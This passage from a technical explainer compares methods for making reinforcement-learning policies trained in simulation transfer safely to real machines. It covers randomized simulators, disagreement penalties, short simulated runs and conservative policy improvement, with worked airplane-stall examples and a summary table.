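In 1997 Jakobi made a bolder claim, that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" a simulation is if controllers perform reliably in it. This sounds absurd for a single fixed simulation, but it is more plausible if the designer varies every doubtful feature so widely from trial to trial that a controller can't perform reliably while depending on any of them. The designer must then know which features are doubtful.

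Later methods vary the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays. Engineers usually draw new values at the start of each simulated run. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the problem with drawing them at every step using a stack of cubes. If the cubes change size while their positions stay fixed, they lose contact or overlap, and the simulator then produces movement that the policy did not cause. Random pushes are easier to apply at every step.

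The method needs a range for each parameter. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy can still depend on details that are wrong, and if they are too wide, it may learn nothing useful. The simulation needed to average over combinations of parameter values can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few important ones.

How often a danger appears in training matters as well. Assume that floating toward the runway scores 100 points if the stalled wing keeps its lift and −100 if it does not, while an ordinary approach always scores 80. If the wing loses its lift in a share p of simulated flights, the floating policy averages

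100 − 200 × p

This is more than 80 whenever p is below 0.1. Even if an engineer represents the real airplane by including the loss of lift in 5 percent of flights, the optimizer still selects the policy that would crash it. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score would avoid this, but a single unrealistic simulator in the set can then make the policy far too cautious.

With enough random simulators, the average score in training is a good estimate of the average over the whole family. This limits the simulation optimization bias, but the average is weak evidence of how well one real machine will score, even if that machine belongs to the family. Guaranteeing an acceptable score on a single machine requires an acceptable score in every simulator of a family that includes it, and random sampling cannot confirm that. Randomization also cannot reveal an error that all the simulators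 share.

In 2010, Koos and colleagues suggested that the policies that score best in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator represents poorly. According to Muratore and colleagues, Koos's group tested some policies on the real robot, used the results to predict how well others would transfer, and balanced that prediction against the simulated score. Unlike randomization alone, this method can reveal an error that all the randomized simulations share, but only if a policy tested on the robot encounters it.

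### Penalties where models disagree

An engineer with only recorded data can train several simulators on it and, as the developers of ANYmal's simulator did with its five output networks, subtract their disagreement from the reward:

penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ × disagreement(s, a)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dann and colleagues count MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, as part of this pessimistic approach. They call it passive because it avoids uncertain regions without checking whether the simulator is wrong there. That is a drawback if more data are available, but an advantage if collecting them could destroy the machine.

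Like Chow and colleagues' penalty, this one guarantees that a policy's real score is at least as high as its penalized score, provided that the penalty is always at least as large as the number of points the simulator's error could add. For example, suppose an ordinary approach scores 80 in simulation with a total penalty of 3, while the floating approach scores 100 with a total penalty of 60. The ordinary approach then ranks higher, with a penalized score of 77 against 40.

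| Policy | Simulated score | Penalty | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 80 | 3 | 77 |
| Floating approach | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The optimizer chooses the ordinary approach unless it finds a third policy with a higher penalized score. That policy's penalized score must be at least 77, and therefore its real score must be too. The engineer does not have to know in advance which policy will win.

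The guarantee no longer holds if the penalty is too small. In the ANYmal audit, the disagreement understated long-range errors by a factor of up to 42. If both penalties in the table were 42 times smaller, the floating approach would win 98.6 to 79.9. An engineer can raise λ to compensate, but needs real data to know by how much.

Agreement between simulators is also weak evidence of accuracy when they share a source of error. If none of their data included a stall, five simulators might predict descent rates of 690, 695, 700, 705 and 710 feet per minute for a stalled airplane that is actually sinking at 2,700. The predictions would have a standard deviation of about 7 feet per minute but an average error of 2,000.

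Having independent errors matters more than the number of simulators. If five teams each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a fault, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. If all five copied the same faulty table, the chance would still be 10 percent. Using different physics programs removes some shared errors. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences when moving policies between Vortex and Bullet, even for rigid bodies. Friction and contact are common causes of such differences. But two programs with the same wrong mass or the same extrapolated aerodynamics will still agree.

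An engineer can also penalize the policy without comparing the predictions of several simulators. The map of angle of attack and sideslip that instructors see already separates measured from extrapolated regions, so the engineer could subtract points whenever the policy enters an extrapolated one. This penalty would miss faults that involve variables absent from the map, such as how fast the aircraft is rotating.

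### Short simulated runs

Short simulated runs also leave less time for errors to build up. The engineer starts a run from a recorded state, lets the policy act for a few steps, and then starts again from another. The method needs a varied set of recorded states, and it limits how far the policy can travel from them in one run.

Suppose an airplane stalls at 12 degrees angle of attack, and simulated runs start from recorded states, which never exceed 8 degrees. If the simulated angle can change by at most 10 degrees per second, a run of 5 steps at 50 steps per second can change it by only 1 degree, so no policy can reach the stall. A half-second run could change it by 5 degrees, enough to reach the stall from 8 degrees.

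The limit on distance does not directly limit the loss. An approach takes minutes but each simulated run lasts a tenth of a second, so the learning algorithm has to estimate the score for the rest of the approach. If that estimate is too high at 9 degrees, the algorithm will reward the policy for flying there, even though no simulated run continues into the stall. A real flight does continue, so the policy may then enter the stall.

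Short runs also do not help with an error that is close to the data or takes effect at once. In the earlier example with actions A and B, one simulated step was enough to make the optimizer choose wrongly. The safe horizon rules out large ranking reversals over a sufficiently short effective horizon, but only if there is a limit on the simulator's worst-case error, and cutting the runs to the same number of steps does not provide one.

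Short runs may also keep the policy from learning a good recovery if that recovery passes through states far from any recording. The engineer can extend the recordings by flying each new policy and starting later runs from the states it reached, but in an airplane this again requires flights in less familiar conditions.

### Staying close to recorded behavior

An engineer who already has a working policy can look for a new one with little risk of performing worse. Petrik and colleagues start with the current policy, a simulator, and a limit on the simulator's error at each state and action. They compare each new policy with the current one on every system within those limits, and choose the policy with the best worst-case gain.

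One of their examples has two possible systems. The scores below include a policy that chooses between two actions at random.

| Policy | Score in system 1 | Score in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each action, used alone, gains nothing in one of the two systems. The random mixture gains 0.5 in both, so it is an improvement whichever system is real. A more common test, which compares the new policy's lowest score with the current policy's highest, would reject the mixture because 1.5 is less than 2, even though those scores come from different systems.

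This approach lets the new policy change its behavior where the simulator is reliable and keep the old behavior elsewhere. If the real system lies within the error limits, the new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the current one. In the faulty approach simulator, a valid limit for the nose-high cell would have to allow an error of 2,000 feet per minute, and the floating policy would then perform badly in at least one possible system. If the engineer set the limit at 10 feet per minute, based on the other cells, the guarantee would not hold.

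Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no one knows an exact method that stays fast for all large problems. Their faster approximation assumes that the simulator makes no error for the actions the current policy chooses. This is reasonable where that policy has produced plenty of data, but less so in emergencies it has rarely encountered.

A simpler method penalizes the policy for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones, without setting explicit error limits. In short tasks, this usually keeps the distribution of states the policy visits close to the data, but small departures add up over longer ones. A policy with a 1 percent chance of departing from the recorded behavior at each step has a 63 percent chance of departing at least once within 100 steps. For a 90 percent chance of no departures during a three-minute approach of 9,000 steps,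 the probability of departing would have to be about 1 in 85,000 per step.

A single departure from the recordings may be harmless, particularly if the policy corrects it, but it may also lead to a state for which the recordings contain no example. A policy that stays close to the recordings keeps many of their weaknesses, so an engineer who wants a much better way of flying will have to allow some departures and test them.

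### What each method needs and bounds

The limits in the table hold only under the stated conditions. Engineers can combine the methods. For example, they can train a policy with randomized parameters and a disagreement penalty, then search for failures of the finished policy.

| Method | What it needs | What it bounds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax game | Real data from the states that the search selects | The difference between simulated and real scores for every policy, if values change smoothly and the search finds the largest total error | The search misses a fault, or the data are too dangerous to collect |
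| Optimization-based clearance | A model, a requirement and ranges for the uncertain properties | The worst violation in the model, if the search finds the true worst point | The model or the ranges are wrong |
| Conformance testing | The same inputs on the simulator and on the real machine or a trusted model | The worst-case error from below; from above only with dense tests and a limit on how quickly the error changes | The search misses an input, or both models share an error |
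| Randomized simulators | Ranges and probabilities for the doubtful parameters | The average score over the family, given enough samples | The real machine lies outside the family, or the average hides a rare danger |
| Disagreement penalty | Several models and a penalty strength | The real score from below, if the penalty always covers the error | The models share an error, or the penalty is too small |
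| Short simulated runs | Many recorded starting states | The distance from the data in each run, if the simulated state can change only at a limited rate | An error takes effect at once, or the estimate of later reward is wrong |
| Improvement on a current policy | A current policy and an error limit for every state and action | The loss compared with the current policy, which is zero if the limits are valid | The limits are too small, or so large that no improvement is possible |
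| Penalty for departing from recorded actions | Recordings of acceptable behavior | How often the policy departs at each step, if the penalty is strong enough | Small departures add up over a long task |
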